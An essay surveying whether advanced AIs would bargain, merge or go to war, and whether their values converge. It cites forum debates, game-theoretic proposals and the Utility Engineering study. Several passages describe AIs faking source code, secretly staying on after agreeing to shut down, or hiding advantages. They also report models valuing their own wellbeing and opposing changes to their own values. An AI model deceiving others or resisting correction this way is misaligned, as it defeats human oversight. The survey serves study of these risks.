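*Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a LessWrong post, compares changing one's own code with cooperating with another agent. In the comments, two people drew opposite conclusions about what superintelligences would do. One had earlier claimed that "any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war with each other", but acknowledged that this was too strong. An AI can state its goals and send its source code as proof, but it can fake the code, and the more advanced the AIs are, the harder it is for either to be sure of the other. Two instances of the same program might be an exception, though even they could cheat.

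The other commenter replied that war wastes resources, so sufficiently rational agents would agree on how a war would probably end and divide things accordingly. If they could not agree, they could fight a war in 1% of the universe, or simulate one, and bind themselves to accept the result. Better still, they could merge:

1. They bargain over the design of a joint AI.
2. They build it somewhere both can watch.
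3. They transfer their resources to it gradually.
4. Both shut down, and the joint AI pursues their combined goals.

The first commenter objected that the last step rewards whichever AI secretly stays on. A weaker side could also drag out the talks while it gained strength, or pretend to have a larger army than it had. A third participant cited Fearon and asked why an AI with a secret advantage would reveal it. The defender of merger proposed that the other side promise that AI a larger share if a check confirmed the advantage. Someone answered that merely admitting to a secret advantage can weaken it.

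The first commenter's best example involved two benevolent superintelligences, A and B. A suspects that B is a paperclip maximiser that might switch A off, so A makes its power supply harder to attack. B sees this and responds, starting an arms race that could end in war. The reply was that rational agents would merge before this began, and that an agent who failed to achieve a shared interest should not count as rational.

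That reply makes the claim true by definition, much as Pearce did when he said that anyone unmoved by agony had not understood it. It leaves open whether real systems would be rational in this demanding sense, and the defender granted that bargaining between AIs is a very hard problem about which almost nothing is known. Both commenters were also discussing AIs that might have different goals. If two AIs already know that they want the same thing, they have little to bargain over, but the commenters disagreed about the step of finding that out.

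### Remedies and their limits

The most direct way for AIs to resolve suspicion is to inspect each other. If revealing everything would endanger an AI, it could copy itself and let a copy of its rival examine that copy. Clifton suggests that the copies could report back only what the originals needed to reach a deal. This method works only if the copies are faithful and simple enough to check.

Merger avoids some of this. An early mailing-list post, *trade or merge?*, argued that it is easier to check a new AI while jointly building it than to prove what code an existing AI is running. If so, the post reasoned, any society of AIs might voluntarily combine into one, which would maximise a weighted average of their utility functions. For two AIs, that is

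u_joint = w × u_A + (1 − w) × u_B

Clifton uses the term "value handshake" for building a successor to carry out such a treaty. When the original AIs have different goals, they must bargain over the weight w. If their motives are identical, every w gives the same result, but they still have to choose the successor's prior. Critch's rule for sharing control of a machine is one way to choose it.

Some AIs might be unable or unwilling to merge. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* expects AIs to merge more easily than humans can cooperate, but notes that an AI built to let people correct it or shut it down could not readily combine with one that wasn't. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an improved AI would threaten the original the way smarter-than-human AI threatens humans. A joint successor would be an improved AI of this kind,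 and the originals could not take the resources back once it held them all. An AI that cared only about outcomes would not mind being replaced if it was certain of the successor's goals.

Clifton suggests that AIs could deal with clashing commitments by including conditional fallbacks in them. If the AIs' first demands are incompatible, they turn to a second bargaining procedure, then to a third if that fails, and so on. Each AI has to include these fallbacks before it knows whether the other has done so, and the fallback procedures can clash too.

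A safe Pareto improvement, proposed by Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, changes what happens when bargaining fails. For instance, two AIs could agree in advance to simulate any war they would have fought and accept the result. Both then do at least as well as they would have without the agreement, however the bargaining goes. But they must still bargain as if the war would be real. If they made bolder demands because failure had become less harmful, they would fail more often and could lose what they had gained. They also need a strong ability to bind themselves to the agreement and to show each other that they have done so.

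A surrogate goal applies a similar idea to threats. A designer makes an AI treat a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as seriously as a threat against what its overseer cares about. A threatener then has no need to target anything the overseer cares about, and if it carries out its threat, it only simulates clouds.

The Center on Long-Term Risk would rather have developers act before their systems meet, by making the systems compatible or by building a single system together. Developers do not yet know which arrangement would favour them, so they should find it easier to agree than their better-informed AIs would. The Center accepts that developers may not cooperate in a close race, and that even systems trained the same way can end up with incompatible rules by chance.

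### Whether values are likely to converge

Bostrom fears that a superintelligence need not share any human values. Petersen (2016) replies in *Superintelligence as superethical* that it would have to reason about its own final goals, which makes ethical goals more likely. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reasoning will lead everyone to the same values. People with different outlooks agree today on the value of health and wealth partly because these help with almost any aim. As technology allows people to pursue exactly what they want, this agreement may break down, just as walkers who leave the same spot in different directions are still close together after 10 metres but not after 100 miles.

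According to Forethought, if there are objective moral truths, advanced minds might discover them without caring about them. Or, if grasping a moral truth does move people to act, they might avoid learning truths that would make them give up what they want. If there are no such truths, Forethought says, nothing would lead different minds to the same answer on the many details a theory of value has to settle, such as which experiences are best and how to weigh one good against another.

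The essay considers it less likely that humans would converge with each other while AIs and aliens did not. If something in the world makes the values of different minds converge, it should affect all minds, and if nothing does, shared human preferences are too vague to make humans converge. The likelier outcomes are therefore almost no convergence or fairly broad convergence. The essay recommends acting mostly as if convergence will be broad, but mainly because people could do more good in that case. It adds that even if nearly everyone in a society held the same moral view, the society could still fail to achieve it if competition rather than deliberate choice shaped the future.

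Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether minds would agree closely enough to bring about a nearly ideal future. On many views, a small disagreement would lose most of the value. Two AIs can avoid war with much less agreement, as long as some settlement is better for both than fighting.

Copying is a more reliable way to get shared goals. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, lists well-aligned goals among the advantages digital minds could gain from duplication. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) imagined groups of software copies of human brains whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Copies might diverge as they had different experiences, so a group could delete each one after a short period of work and replace it from the same saved state (quoted in *Shulman On Superorgs*). The group could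 also test the copies' loyalty in staged situations.

Such tests are needed because a copy of a selfish person would start with the same character and still put itself first. A group whose members are at peace with each other may also be dangerous to everyone else, since Shulman thought superorganisms could increase the risk of overriding human values.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 imagined outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid striking the Earth. They used the choices to estimate each model's utility function, and found that more capable models had more similar utilities, even across model families. They suspect that this is because the models learned from much of the same text.

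If they are right, the models agree because they had similar teachers, and their agreement is little evidence on whether reasoning leads minds to the same values. Systems that learned mainly from their own experience might stop becoming more alike. Part of the trend could also come from measurement, because weaker models chose less consistently, which makes their values look less similar than they are. Suppose the true correlation between any two models' values was always 0.9. If half the variation in weak models' measured utilities were noise, the measured correlation between them would be 0.45. With only 5% noise among strong models, it would be about 0.86, even though their values were no more alike.

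Many of the outcomes were also about the model itself, such as "You receive $500,000". Two models that both score this highly give the same answer, but "you" refers to a different model in each case. In another test, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. So some of the convergence that Mazeika and colleagues measured may be on symmetric wants, the kind that gave Francis and Charles a reason to fight.

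Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their own values. If later systems act on that preference, they may resist the compromises that merging requires. But the models had to pick one of two options, with no way to indicate indifference, and all are well behind current models.

### Peace without convergence

Agents with different values can often live in peace because they want different things. Forethought imagines a majority with ordinary moral views and a minority of utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible. The majority could turn the Milky Way into its idea of utopia and leave every other reachable galaxy to the minority. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups might also trade because one is more patient than the other. Or they might share a world that suits both, such as one whose inhabitants are blissful and wise.

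Such bargains are vulnerable to threats, which identical motives would remove. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he pays her. Superintelligence might make contracts impossible to break, but Forethought warns that carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the value of trade.

Partial convergence can make trade harder. In the essay's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but serve different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie has more to gain from trading with Claudia than with Bob, even though Bob's outlook is closer to hers. The same pattern appears if two AIs each count only the galaxies used as they would like, and either divide 100 galaxies equally or trade them where that helps.

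| What the two AIs want | Share of its wishes that each can have |
|---|---|
| Different galaxies | All |
| The same galaxies for different purposes | Half |
| The same galaxies for the same purpose | All |

Two AIs whose values were gradually converging could pass through all three rows in turn, and they would have more to fight over halfway to agreement than when they had nothing in common.
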